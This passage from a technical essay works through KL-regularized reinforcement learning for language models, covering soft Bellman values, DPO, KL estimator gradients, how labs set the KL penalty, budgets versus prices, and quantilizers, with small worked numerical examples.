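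Exact conditioning assigns a value of 0.84 to searching and 0.77 to writing. These values depend only on how often the base model succeeds, regardless of whether success depends on the agent's own tokens or on the search engine. The soft Bellman recursion also assigns 0.77 to writing, because the agent can learn to produce the right fix, but it assigns 0.2 to searching.

The policy obtained by exact conditioning searches two thirds of the time and succeeds in 47% of runs. The optimal policy writes its own fix in 99.7% of runs, and almost all of those fixes work. The posterior over whole runs has a KL divergence of 1.89 nats from the base model's distribution, but 1.07 of those nats come from making searches nearly always succeed, which training cannot do.

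A simple way to train an agent is to collect many runs and train the model to imitate the successful ones. This is exact conditioning with a very low β, so it has the same flaw. Two thirds of the successes here are lucky searches. Policy-gradient training on the KL-regularized objective avoids the flaw in principle, because it samples the tool's real outputs, averages the reward over them and changes only the probabilities of the model's own tokens. It still needs enough runs to distinguish good decisions from lucky ones.

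### Fine-tuning as Bayesian conditioning

Exact conditioning is correct for a model that writes a complete response without tools, and Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) apply it to fine-tuning in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The original model is the prior, exp(reward/β) is the evidence, and the tilted model is the posterior that training tries to approximate. They argue that this reading explains the KL penalty, since maximizing reward alone would leave the model producing only its highest-scoring responses. It also distinguishes choosing a target distribution that doesn't express what people want from failing to approximate the target. Either training or filtering the original model's samples can approximate it. But the reading doesn't establish that the posterior is the right target, since people who want varied answers could reward variety directly. Korbak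 and colleagues also acknowledge that their account doesn't explain why reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL during training, and that it offers little help in choosing settings such as β.

### Ignorance about the environment

So far we have assumed that the agent knows the probabilities of different outcomes, but a learning agent often doesn't. In *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) object that the inference framework ignores this uncertainty, even though it is described in terms of posteriors. An optimality variable depends on the agent's current estimate of the reward but not on how sure the agent is of that estimate.

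In the simplest example, one action gives a reward of 1, another gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, and several others give 0.999. The agent doesn't know which reward the second action gives, and both are equally likely. Over many episodes, a sensible agent tries the unknown action once and then knows which action is best. That test loses at most 3 compared with taking the action that gives 1. A soft policy uses the unknown action's average reward, which is 0, and so rarely tries it. With ten actions, a uniform base policy and β = 0.1, it does so about once in 200,000 episodes. A higher β makes it try the action sooner but also makes its choices more random. Even with the best β, its expected loss grows in proportion to the number of actions, while the best possible strategy loses 1.5 on average, however many actions there are.

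The problem is worse when information lies several steps away. Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023), in *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, consider a chain of L states with a reward of either 1 or −1 at the far end. The two values are equally likely at the outset, and the reward is the same in every episode. Each move along the chain carries a tiny penalty, and the agent may leave at any point without penalty. Soft Q-learning, which learns soft action values from experience, stays on the chain with probability one half at each state. The number of episodes it needs to reach the end therefore grows as 2^L, which is on the order of a million for a chain of 20. Thompson sampling, which draws one possible environment from its beliefs and acts on it for a whole episode, needs two episodes on average.

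Tarbouriech and colleagues also treat reinforcement learning as inference, but about a different event. They call a state-action pair optimal if the best policy for the true, unknown environment would visit it, and they infer the probability of this from the agent's beliefs. A step along the chain is optimal only if the reward at the end is 1, in which case the agent should go all the way. Computing the probability exactly is usually intractable, so their method, VAPOR, solves an approximate optimization problem. On the chain, VAPOR reaches the end in the first episode.

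O'Donoghue and colleagues suggest a smaller change, called K-learning. It keeps the soft recursion but adjusts β on a schedule and gives each action a bonus that shrinks as the agent tries that action more often. The bonus comes from a log of averaged exponentials over the agent's *beliefs* about the environment. The same operation caused trouble when applied to chance, but here the optimism it produces is deliberate. *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (2023) builds a training method on the same optimism.

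Optimism helps here because an agent can find out what it doesn't know and then act on it. Suppose the earlier gamble, which gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.01, is a machine that either always gives the reward or never does, and the agent doesn't know which. Trying it once lowers expected reward by 0.29 compared with the safe option. If the machine does give the reward, the agent gains 0.7 in every later episode, so a single trial is worthwhile if there are at least 43 episodes in total. If the machine instead draws a fresh result each time, no number of trials makes it worth playing. *EUBRL* (2025) adds an "uncertainty" variable beside the optimality variable, so that the agent gives more weight to exploring where it is unsure and more to reward where it is confident.

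O'Donoghue and colleagues also grant that algorithms from the original framework perform very well when exploration isn't the bottleneck and are often easy to build. Their objection concerns how an agent learns about an unknown environment. The soft Bellman recursion still finds the best KL-regularized policy once the environment and reward are known. Exploration can still be a problem in language-model training. If the base model almost never writes a good solution, the optimal policy may give that solution a high probability while training by sampling never finds it.

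## Language models: soft values of tokens and how training charges the KL

When a language model writes without tools and receives its reward at the end, a token matters only through the soft value of the text it leads to. Rearranging the optimal policy from the soft Bellman recursion gives

β ln( π*(token | text) / π₀(token | text) ) = V(text + token) − V(text),

where the soft value of a finished response is its reward. The right-hand side is the token's *soft advantage*. We can read it off an optimally trained model by comparing its token probabilities with the base model's. Cohen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Policy Optimization*, connect this to the optimality event of the inference framework. A token has a positive soft advantage if adding it makes that event likelier when the base model writes the rest.

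When the soft advantages are summed over a whole response, the intermediate soft values cancel, leaving R − V(prompt). In the two-token model at β ≈ 0.228, the prompt has a soft value of 0.5. In the string "aa", the first token has a soft advantage of 0.345 and the second 0.155, which add up to 1 − 0.5. In "ab", the first token again has 0.345 and the "b" has −0.845, which add up to 0 − 0.5. The soft advantages thus split one score for the whole string into a separate credit for each token, and in "ab" only the "b" gets negative credit.

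### Learning from pairs of responses

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which people preferred. It assumes the probability of a preference depends on the difference between the two rewards. Each reward equals V(prompt) plus β times the summed log ratios, and V(prompt) is the same for both responses, so it cancels. DPO can therefore fit the preferences by adjusting only the log ratios, without a reward model or an estimate of any soft value.

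The original derivation of DPO treats the whole response as one action. *From r to Q* derives it again token by token, and shows that the log ratios of a DPO model are soft advantages for some token-level reward that fits the preferences. That reward is not unique. For example, adding 0.3 to the reward for a first "a" and subtracting 0.3 from the reward for whatever token follows it leaves the total for every complete string unchanged, so the optimal policy and the preferences stay the same. The log ratios are one consistent way of dividing the credit, and they need not match where a person would say the reward was earned.

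The paper tests how credit is divided among tokens on a summary of a Reddit post about a job offer. It changes the salary in a correct summary from 38k to 250k and the "entry level" position to a "management" one, then computes the log ratios of a DPO model with 2.8 billion parameters on both versions. The ratios differ clearly at the false tokens and are about the same elsewhere. This is encouraging, but it is a hand-picked example, not a measured success rate.

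The same algebra explains why the probability of the preferred responses often falls during DPO training. Averaged over the base model's responses, the log ratio of the trained model's probability to the base model's is −KL(π₀‖π), which can't be positive. People usually fine-tune the base model on the preferred responses first, so those responses are typical of its output. Any movement away from the base model then makes them less likely on average, even while the gap between preferred and rejected responses widens.

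### Next-token models and whole-sequence scores

Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, compare two ways to define a distribution over responses. An energy-based model gives each complete response a score R and makes its probability proportional to exp(R). An autoregressive model, the usual kind of language model, scores each possible next token and normalizes at every step. If r is the part of the sequence score that a token contributes, the next-token score that gives the same distribution is

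q(text, token) = r(text, token) + V(text + token),

where V is the log of the summed exponentials of q at the next step. The last term is absent for the end token. This is the soft Bellman recursion with β = 1 and the base model's log probabilities included in the score. Blondel and colleagues reach it from the chain rule of probability, and prove that the map is a bijection: each r has exactly one q, and the reverse.

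Computing r from q takes a number of operations proportional to the vocabulary size times the length of the response, but computing q from r requires a sum over all possible continuations. The number of operations for that sum grows exponentially with length, so training has to approximate it.

If the learned next-token scores are off by at most ε, the KL between the two distributions is at most 2Tε, where T is the maximum length. For 1,000 tokens, this bound is 2 nats when ε is 0.001 and 200 nats when ε is 0.1. The paper shows that a large enough transformer can make ε as small as we like, although its internal width must grow with the vocabulary. In tests on models small enough to compute the sums exactly, both kinds of model reached the same minimum loss.

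Predicting one token at a time does not in itself prevent a model from planning ahead, because the right next-token scores already contain the value of every possible future. Blondel and colleagues argue that the exact minimum of the next-token training loss accounts for the future, so failures to plan ahead must come from not reaching that minimum. This is their answer to critics who call next-token training short-sighted by construction.

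The theorem applies to functions with unlimited capacity, such as a table with a separate entry for every possible text. Blondel and colleagues acknowledge that a real model must estimate a complicated sum over futures from the past text alone, and that they have not compared how hard it is to learn q and r. The bijection also applies to models that plan badly. Even a model that regularly writes itself into dead ends exactly matches some sequence score, namely the log of its own sequence probabilities. So the existence of a matching score is not evidence that a model plans toward any goal we care about.

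*Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* puts it more strongly in its ICML 2026 lay summary, which describes a perfect next-word predictor as "acting as if it had planned out its entire response in advance". The claim depends heavily on the predictor being perfect, and it concerns the model's output probabilities, not how the model computes them.

### Training methods that fit the recursion

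The standard training algorithm, *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), makes a token more likely if the outcome was better than a learned estimate of the expected outcome, and it limits how much each update can change the token's probability. Several recent methods instead fit the model to the recursion, adjusting it until its log ratios are consistent with the rewards.

*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* writes the soft action value as

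Q(text, token) = β ln( π(token | text) / π₀(token | text) ) + V(text),

where V comes from a small extra output on the language model. It then fits Q by least squares to a mix of the rewards that followed and the model's own later value estimates. The policy has no loss of its own, because changing Q changes the log ratios. On summarization and dialogue tasks with models of about 1 billion parameters, the method matched PPO on reward and on the reward obtained at a given KL. Another language model, acting as a judge, preferred its outputs to PPO's at every KL price tested, though with only 32 prompts per task the margins are uncertain.

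The paper also proves that its updates are equivalent to those of a version of PPO with an added penalty for moving away from the previous policy. The penalty's strength is β(1 − α)/α, where α sets how far each update moves toward its target. All the experiments use α = 1, which makes the penalty zero.

Cohen and colleagues' Soft Policy Optimization removes the extra output. It estimates V(prompt) once, before training, and defines the soft value of a partial response as V(prompt) plus β times the sum of the log ratios so far. The recursion then holds at every token before the last, because the average of π/π₀ under the base model is the sum of π over all tokens, which is 1, and the log of 1 is 0. Training only has to fit the value at the end of the response to the reward.

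Cohen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on programming contests, with a reward of 0 for a correct program and −1 for a wrong one. Soft Policy Optimization did better than PPO on pass@10, the share of problems solved by at least one of ten attempts. Its score improved steadily, while PPO's declined somewhat. PPO did better on single attempts, solving 8.4% of problems against 6.0% for Soft Policy Optimization, or 6.3% when half of the latter's training data came from stored solutions. They explain that PPO soon settled on one solution per problem, while their method kept more of the base model's variety. Soft Policy Optimization also trained 85% faster, because it can learn from responses that an older copy of the model wrote and so needs to transfer model weights between machines less often.

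Their β was 1/ln(100,000), or about 0.087. At that value, the exact optimal policy would solve a problem 99% of the time if the base model solved it once in a thousand attempts. The KL penalty therefore probably explains little of the low scores, which more likely reflect the difficulty of learning and of generalizing to new problems.

Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025), in *ShiQ*, find the soft value inside the model itself. A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for each token, and then normalizes the scores into probabilities. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the model can use that number to store something else. ShiQ uses it to store the soft value, which it defines as

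V(text) = β × (log-normalizer of the model − log-normalizer of the base model).

At each position in a response, ShiQ fits this value to the remaining reward minus β times the remaining log ratios. Measuring logits relative to the base model's gives training a sensible starting point. If all rewards are zero, the base model already satisfies the equation and training leaves it unchanged.

With one reward per response, ShiQ did about as well on a 7-billion-parameter model as an earlier method that compares pairs of responses, and it reached higher rewards than DPO. It did better than both methods on a benchmark where the model calls functions over several turns and receives a reward at each turn. An experiment in a small grid world suggests why. The agent could collect a reward of 4 on the way to a final reward of 3, and only ShiQ consistently found both, because the other methods learned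 from whole-trajectory totals. All these experiments used fixed datasets.

### When local targets add up to the whole-response optimum

KL-Regularized Policy Optimization (KLPO), from Zhang, measures the KL from the *sampler*, the copy of the model that generated the training data, rather than from a frozen original. In large training runs, the sampler may be many updates behind the model in training. The response-level form of KLPO trains β times the summed log ratios to match the reward minus a constant for each prompt. The token-level form trains β times each log ratio to match the sampler's ordinary advantage minus a constant for each partial text. The ordinary advantage is how much the token changes the expected reward if the sampler writes the rest.

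The two forms usually have different optima. Zhang states that the token-level targets multiply to the whole-response optimum only when the normalizing constants have the same sum along every response. In the two-token model with the base model as sampler, the ordinary advantages along a string sum to its reward minus 0.1, as tilting the whole response requires. But each token distribution also needs its own normalizer, which lowers the log probability of both continuations by 1.516 after a first "a" and by nothing after a first "b", because the second token then no longer affects the reward. Strings that begin with "a" therefore end up too unlikely, and the success rate is 0.684 instead of the optimum's 0.9.

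This is the same loss as in the earlier shortcut with ordinary values, and replacing the ordinary advantages with optimal soft ones removes it. But ordinary advantages are much easier to obtain, because a single finished response gives an unbiased estimate of the expected reward from each of its partial texts. KLPO's token-level form can therefore learn from one response per prompt, even when tools return random results. Zhang proves these properties but leaves large-scale tests to later work.

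### Estimating soft values from the base model and steering with them

If the reward is 0 or 1, the soft value of a partial text depends only on the probability p that the base model goes on to succeed:

V = β ln( 1 − p + p × e^(1/β) ).

Estimating V then requires only counting successes among the base model's completions. Cohen and colleagues did this with 800 completions per prompt, which works well unless success is rare. If the base model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, 800 attempts contain no success 45% of the time. In that case, the estimate of V(prompt) is −1 on their reward scale, while the true value is −0.60. If the model later samples a correct program during training, the target is to make that program 100,000 times as likely as it was under the base model, although the right factor is about 990. The model can't reach this target for every correct program, because their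 probabilities would add up to 100.

They also estimated soft values partway through responses. Sampling completions at every token would take a lot of compute, so they split each response in half and kept splitting only the segments over which the success probability changed. Fitting the model to these estimates improved its results noticeably. Just adding the sampled completions to the training data did not, so the benefit came from assigning credit to the right tokens.

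Soft values can also steer a model without training it, by exponentially tilting the base model's next-token probabilities. With exact values, the steered model has the same total KL as an optimally trained one. Estimating each value from fresh completions is rarely practical. With 20 candidates per token and 100 completions per candidate, a 500-token response takes a million completions. Zhou and colleagues avoided this by training a small model to predict the values.

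A related method, *proxy tuning*, needs no explicit value estimates. It multiplies a larger model's token probabilities by a power of the ratio of a small model's token probabilities after fine-tuning to those before. *From r to Q* points out that this ratio is an exponentiated soft advantage, so the small model acts as a value function for the large one.

The paper also connects soft values to search. Looking for the continuation with the best combination of reward, base-model log probability and future soft value is the same as looking for the likeliest continuation under the optimal policy. *Beam search* looks for the likeliest continuation by keeping several of the likeliest partial texts at each step. With five beams, the DPO model's summaries beat the human-preferred ones 10–15% more often than with one beam. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and won less often.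 Search moves the output further from the base model than sampling does. In the two-token model, always picking the likeliest string, "aa", gives a total KL of 2.303 nats, compared with 1.758 for sampling from the optimal policy.

### Charging for the KL in the reward or in the loss

Training code can penalize the KL by subtracting β times each token's log ratio from that token's reward, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT in 2022, or by adding a separate KL term to the loss.

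The gradient of the total KL shows what the charge should do. Differentiating the average log ratio over sampled responses gives

∇KL = E[ Σₜ ∇ln π(aₜ|sₜ) × ( log ratio at step t + log ratios at all later steps ) ].

Log ratios before step t drop out because the token at step t can't affect them. The log ratio at step t gives the direct effect of changing the token distribution at sₜ. Later log ratios matter because the token also determines which texts the model will continue from, and the model may depart further from the base model after some texts than after others.

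When the KL penalty is part of the reward, the algorithm includes the later terms automatically, because it credits each token with all the reward that follows. A KL term in the loss usually treats the texts in the batch as fixed and lowers the per-step KL along each one, which leaves out the later terms. Tang and Munos (2025) warn in *On a Few Pitfalls in KL Divergence Gradient Estimation for RL* that code of this kind computes only part of the gradient.

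At the two-token model's optimum, raising the probability of a first "a" by one percentage point adds about 0.037 nats of KL at the first token. It also adds about 0.006 nats at the second, because the model more often reaches the state where its second-token distribution also differs from the base model's. If the gradient omits the second-token KL, the model learns to write "a" first slightly too often, like the agent that ignored its later KL penalty.

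That error is usually small, but it can be large when an early token commits the model to a long departure from the reference model. Suppose an opening phrase leads to a style of reasoning that adds 40 nats of KL over the rest of the response. At β = 0.01, choosing the phrase should reduce the objective by 0.4. A KL term in the loss penalizes the unusual reasoning at each later token, but it doesn't penalize the choice of opening phrase for the KL that follows.

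### Three estimators and their gradients

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, examine a separate problem, which arises even if we treat the whole response as one action. Programmers usually estimate the KL from samples with one of three formulas. With δ = π₀/π for the sampled response, they are

- k1 = −ln δ, the plain log ratio, which is right on average but noisy;
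- k2 = ½(ln δ)², which is biased but less noisy;
- k3 = δ − 1 − ln δ, which is right on average, never negative and often less noisy than k1.

A formula that estimates the KL well can still have the wrong gradient. If we use k1 as a loss and differentiate it on samples from the current model, the gradient is ∇ln π, which averages to zero. The loss then adds noise and does nothing to keep the model near the base policy. Using k2 as a loss gives the same gradient as putting k1 in the reward, which is the correct gradient for a whole response.

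Each choice amounts to multiplying ∇ln π by a coefficient. A positive coefficient makes the sampled response less likely, and a negative one makes it more likely.

| How likely the response is, relative to the base model | k1 in reward, or k2 as loss | k3 as loss | k1 as loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 4.61 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 2 times | 0.69 | 0.50 | 1 |
| equally | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| half | −0.69 | −1 | 1 |
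| one hundredth | −4.61 | −99 | 1 |

Near the base model, k3 is a good approximation. Far from it, k3 hardly restrains a response that has become much more likely, and pushes very hard when a response that has become much rarer turns up in a batch. Averaging (1 − π₀/π)∇ln π over the current model's samples gives the gradient of KL(π₀‖π), the KL with its arguments reversed. A model trained this way is penalized only lightly for concentrating on a few unusual responses, but heavily for abandoning common ones.

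This matters because k3 is widely used. *Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model, samples several responses to each prompt, compares their rewards, and adds k3 to the loss. Liu and colleagues attribute the choice to k3's good reputation as an estimator. GRPO applies k3 token by token, so the penalty's gradient also lacks the terms for later steps.

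They also point out that implementations that put the KL in the loss usually omit a necessary correction. Training often reuses responses that a slightly older copy of the model generated, and each response needs a weight to correct for the difference between the two copies. When the KL is part of the reward, PPO's probability ratio supplies this weight.

### Averaging over tokens

Some code divides the KL by the number of tokens in the response. If it doesn't also divide the reward, the effective coefficient on the total KL is β/T for a response of T tokens. With β = 0.1, the coefficient is 0.001 for a response of 100 tokens and 0.00001 for one of 10,000. It therefore falls as a model learns to reason at greater length, even if β is fixed. The model can also reduce its penalty by padding. If it departs from the base model by 20 nats over 100 tokens and then writes 100 more tokens exactly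 as the base model would, its total KL stays at 20 nats but its average KL per token halves.

Zhang shows that dividing the squared error of a whole response by its length does not change the optimum. At equal error, a response of 100 tokens then counts ten times as much as one of 1,000, which affects which responses a model with limited capacity fits best. Dividing the summed log ratio inside the error does change the optimum, because the sum must then grow in proportion to length to match the same reward.

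The original GRPO divides both the reward term and the KL term by response length. The weight of KL relative to reward therefore stays at β within each response, but long responses have less influence per token. In particular, a long wrong answer is penalized less per token than a short one.

### Adjusting the price to reach a target

It is hard to know in advance which β will produce a given KL. Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, let the training code find it. After each batch, the code measures the KL and compares it with a target. It then multiplies β by

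1 + 0.1 × (measured KL − target)/target,

with the relative error limited to 20% in either direction. The price can therefore change by at most 2% per update, and it takes about 35 updates to double.

In the two-token model, a target of 1.758 nats would lead the controller to a β of about 0.228, at which the optimal policy has that KL. A target of 3 nats would never be met, because even a model that always writes "aa" has a KL of only 2.303 nats. The controller would keep lowering β toward zero. The target also applies to the average over prompts, so a model can meet it while departing far from the reference model on a few prompts and hardly at all on the rest.

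### What laboratories do

Published training methods since 2025 differ on whether to keep the KL penalty. Mistral reports that it removed the penalty when training its Magistral models (2025) because the model moved far from the reference anyway, and storing and running a second model for the comparison was not worth the compute. ByteDance also set β to zero in DAPO, its 2025 training recipe, on the grounds that a model has to move far from its starting point to learn long chains of reasoning.

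DeepSeek kept a small KL penalty for R1-Zero, the version of R1 trained by reinforcement learning alone. It set β to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest model every 400 steps. NVIDIA's ProRL also resets its reference periodically. Liu and colleagues cite ProRL as evidence that the KL term still helps prevent overfitting and keep long runs stable, and note that ProRL uses k2 as the loss. In its V3.2 report (December 2025), DeepSeek adds to k3 the missing correction for older samples. It also reports that the best penalty strength depends on the domain, and that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics.

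A KL coefficient of β = 0.001 barely limits how far training can move a model from the base model to get a correct answer. If the reward is 0 or 1, a certain success can offset up to 1,000 nats of KL, enough to justify a response that the base model would practically never write. GRPO weakens the penalty further on hard prompts because it divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group. When 1% of responses succeed, the standard deviation is about 0.1, so the effective coefficient is a tenth of β. Such a small penalty can still discourage changes that don't increase the reward. For example, a drift in style that adds 50 nats reduces the objective by 0.05.

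Resetting the reference removes the penalty for earlier departures, so the penalty in the training logs can stay small while the model moves steadily away from where it began. A model trained with no penalty can also move steadily away, even if every update is small. For small moves, the KL grows with the square of the distance, so ten updates of 0.001 nats each in the same direction leave the model about 0.1 nats from its starting point, although the KLs of the individual updates sum to only 0.01.

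Anyone who has kept the initial model can still measure the total KL by averaging log ratios over sampled responses. The trained model's probabilities must be the ones it actually sampled from, which, as Zhang stresses, can differ from those in the training code. Many systems also lower the *temperature* when sampling, which sharpens the token probabilities and adds KL without any training. If a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, halving the temperature changes them to 0.94 and 0.06. The resulting KL is 0.081 nats per choice, or 81 nats over a thousand such tokens.

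## A price, a total budget or a cap at every step

Training code usually fixes β, the price per unit of KL, and leaves the total KL unconstrained. A designer could instead set a KL budget K for the whole trajectory, or cap the per-step KL at some ε in every state. A price and the corresponding budget give the same policy, but a cap generally gives a different one.

### Every budget has a price

Write V_β for the soft value of the starting state at price β. No policy's reward minus β times its total KL can exceed V_β, so any policy whose total KL is at most K satisfies

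expected reward ≤ V_β + βK.

This limit holds for every β. At the β where the optimal policy's total KL is exactly K, that policy's expected reward equals the limit, V_β + βK, so no policy within the budget does better. In optimization theory, this β is the *Lagrange multiplier* of the budget, and finding it by minimizing V_β + βK over β is the *dual problem*.

Such a price exists for any budget that restricts the agent. For each policy, reward minus β times KL is a straight line in β with slope −KL. V_β is the maximum of these lines at each β, so its slope is minus the optimal policy's KL. A maximum of straight lines is convex, so this slope never decreases and the KL never increases as β rises. As β goes from near zero to very large values, the KL falls from that of the reward-maximizing policy to zero. In the two-token model, the reward-maximizing policy has a KL of 2.303 nats, so a larger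 budget does not restrict the agent. A budget of 1 nat corresponds to β ≈ 0.334 and a success rate of 0.689.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues use this duality in their robot-control algorithm. They found β hard to choose because reward and KL have no common scale, so they set a limit ε and let the code find the price by minimizing

βε + β × (average over states of ln E_π[exp(Q/β)]),

which is the one-step version of V_β + βK. Their limit covers a single update, measured from the current policy and averaged over states. It doesn't bound the distance from the original policy after many updates. The controller of Ziegler and colleagues, which nudges β after each batch until the measured KL meets a target, looks for the same multiplier by trial.

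### Where the KL goes

A total KL budget has a single multiplier, β, that applies at every step and in every state. If one more nat increased reward more at step 3 than at step 40, the agent could get more reward by moving some KL from step 40 to step 3. At the optimum, the last nat therefore adds β of reward wherever the agent uses it. When β is large, the per-step KL in a state is roughly Var_π₀(Q)/(2β²), so the agent uses a lot of KL on tokens that decide the outcome and almost none where the alternatives all lead to similar soft values.

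Equal caps at every step prevent the model from concentrating its KL on the few steps that matter most. Suppose one token in a 1,000-token response decides success, and the base model writes the right token there 1% of the time. Always writing it requires 4.6 nats. A cap of 0.01 nats per token allows up to 10 nats in total, but at the decisive token it lets the model raise its chance only from 1% to about 2.7%. The other 9.99 nats can be used only at tokens that don't affect success. In general, a cap of ε at each of T steps allows a total KL of up to Tε, so it can be too tight at the important steps even when the total it allows is large.

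The loss can be visible even with two steps. If we split the two-token model's budget of 1.758 nats into two caps of 0.879, the model can write the first "a" with probability 0.817. It can then write the second "a" every time, which takes only 0.693 nats, but the unused part of that cap can't be used for the first token, so the success rate is 0.817 instead of 0.9. A cap does guarantee a limit on the KL in every state, including rare ones, which a limit on the total does not.

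Some training methods instead vary the KL coefficient. *ARES* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) trains models to reason about images and text, using a coefficient that depends on the problem's difficulty and drops wherever the model's predictions stay uncertain over several consecutive tokens. Varying the coefficient raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 53.4% to 54.7%. The duality argument implies that, with exact optimization, unequal coefficients give less reward for the same average KL, whether they differ between tokens or between prompts. A single coefficient also already concentrates KL on consequential tokens. The gain therefore probably comes from something the argument leaves out, such as more exploration during training.

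### How much KL a price produces

When whole responses are tilted by their reward, we can work out exactly how the total KL depends on β. Let λ = 1/β and

Λ(λ) = ln E_π₀[exp(λR)].

The first derivative Λ′ is the mean reward under the tilted policy, and the second derivative Λ″ is the variance of reward under that policy. The log ratio of a response with reward R is λR − Λ. Averaging it over the tilted policy gives

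KL = λΛ′ − Λ,

and differentiating with respect to λ gives

dKL/dλ = λΛ″ = (1/β) × Var_π*(R).

As 1/β increases, the mean reward rises at the rate Λ″, which is the variance of the reward under the tilted distribution. The KL rises at 1/β times that rate. Dividing the first rate by the second shows again that the mean reward rises by β per extra nat of KL.

In the two-token model at β ≈ 0.228, the success rate is 0.9, the variance is 0.09 and 1/β is 4.39. The total KL therefore rises by about 0.09 × 4.39 ≈ 0.4 nats per unit of 1/β. At β = 0.1 the variance is almost zero and the KL rises by only about 0.004 nats per unit of 1/β, so it levels off.

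The variance depends on the task, so the same price produces different totals. Here is what β = 0.1 does when the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

| Base model's success rate | Success rate after tilting | Total KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99995 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.9996 | 2.30 |
| 0.001 | 0.957 | 6.43 |
| 0.000001 | 0.022 | 0.19 |

The easy task needs little KL. In the last row, certain success would take 13.8 nats, a penalty of 1.38 for a reward of 1, so the policy stays close to the base model. A training run that mixes such prompts under one KL coefficient uses most of its KL on problems that the base model solves rarely, but not extremely rarely.

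The total KL also depends on the number of rewards. Consider a fair coin with a reward of 1 for each head and β = 1. The tilted coin shows heads 73% of the time and has a KL of 0.111 nats per toss. The total is 1.1 nats over ten tosses and 111 over a thousand. With a single reward of 0 or 1 at the end, the optimal policy's KL can't exceed 1/β, which is 1 nat here, however long the response is.

### Reconsidering halfway

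A plan is *consistent over time* if an agent that re-solves the rest of the problem partway through would still choose to follow it. This always holds with a fixed price on KL, because the soft value of a state depends only on future rewards and KL penalties, and the KL already used affects neither.

In financial mathematics, a *risk measure* turns an uncertain future loss into a single number. The entropic risk measure has the same form as the soft value, with 1/β as its parameter. *Dynamic risk measures* (2010) proves that it is consistent over time when that parameter stays constant, and cites a result that no other measure in a broad class of convex risk measures has this property.

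With a total budget, by contrast, an agent that replans partway through can exceed its original limit. In the two-token model with a budget of 1 nat, the best plan uses 0.637 nats on the first token and 0.501 on the second if the first is "a", which happens 72% of the time. If the agent replans after writing "a", with a new budget of 1 nat, it will always write a second "a", because that takes only 0.693 nats. This raises the total KL to 1.138 nats, above the original budget of 1.

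The excess grows with the number of steps. Say an agent has a budget of 0.5 nats for 100 tosses of a fair coin, with a reward for each head. The best plan spreads the budget evenly, at 0.005 nats per toss. An agent that receives a fresh 0.5 nats before every toss spends 0.5/100 on the first, 0.5/99 on the second, and so on, until it spends the whole 0.5 on the last. The total is

0.5 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100) = 2.6 nats,

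about five times the budget. At every toss, the agent was within its limit for the rest of the episode. If it wrongly expected every toss to be the last one worth influencing, it would spend 50 nats.

To stay consistent, the agent has to track how much budget the original plan left for its current state. Call this k(s). It satisfies

k(s) = KL( π(·|s) ‖ π₀(·|s) ) + E[k(s′)],

and it equals K at the start. In the example, k is 0.501 after "a" and zero after "b". Subtracting what the agent has spent would leave only 0.363 nats after "a". That is too little, because the budget is an average over episodes and the plan saves nothing for the episodes that begin with "b". (A limit that must hold in every single episode needs a policy built for that purpose.) Carrying β forward from the start is simpler than carrying k(s), and it gives the same plan.

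*Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems* (2010) shows more generally that adding a limit on an expectation to a control problem makes the best plan inconsistent if the agent looks only at the usual state, and that a suitably enlarged state makes it consistent again. Economists met the same issue with the limit placed on distortions of the model instead of on the agent's policy. In *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (2004), Hansen, Sargent and colleagues study a decision maker who distrusts a model of the economy and plans for its worst distortion within a limit on relative entropy, another name for KL. *Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers* (2018) explains how tracking "continuation entropy", the counterpart of k(s), lets economists treat the budget version like the price version. It also notes that the two versions rank possible plans differently but are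 observationally equivalent, so an observer who sees only the chosen plan can't tell which one produced it.

### Selecting the top fraction, once or at every step

A *quantilizer* limits the largest ratio between the new policy's probabilities and the base policy's, rather than the average log ratio that KL measures. Jessica Taylor proposed it in 2015, while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), for agents whose reward leaves out some of what people care about. A quantilizer ranks the base policy's options by expected reward and samples from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. Each option it keeps becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and the rest become impossible. If the base policy's options carry some hidden harm that is never negative, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the base policy's. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced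 Taylor's work, gives the factor as 10 for q = 0.1 and states that quantilizers are optimal among strategies with this kind of guarantee.

One way to build a quantilizer is to keep sampling from the base policy until an option scores above a threshold. Its KL is ln(1/q), as for any agent that keeps a fraction q of the base policy's outcomes in their original proportions. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to estimate this KL without computing any probabilities. If the agent needed M attempts, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M−1) equals the KL on average.

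Now suppose the agent acts over T = 10 steps. If it selects once, from the top tenth of complete trajectories, no trajectory becomes more than 10 times as likely, and the total KL is 2.3 nats. If it selects from the top tenth of actions at each step, a trajectory that survives every selection becomes 10¹⁰ times as likely, and the total KL is 23 nats. A ten-step disaster that the base policy causes once in a trillion episodes could then happen once in a hundred. To keep the overall factor at 10, the agent would have to keep the top 79% of actions at each step, since 0.794¹⁰ is about 0.1. MIRI warns in its announcement that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and this multiplication is one reason to expect that.

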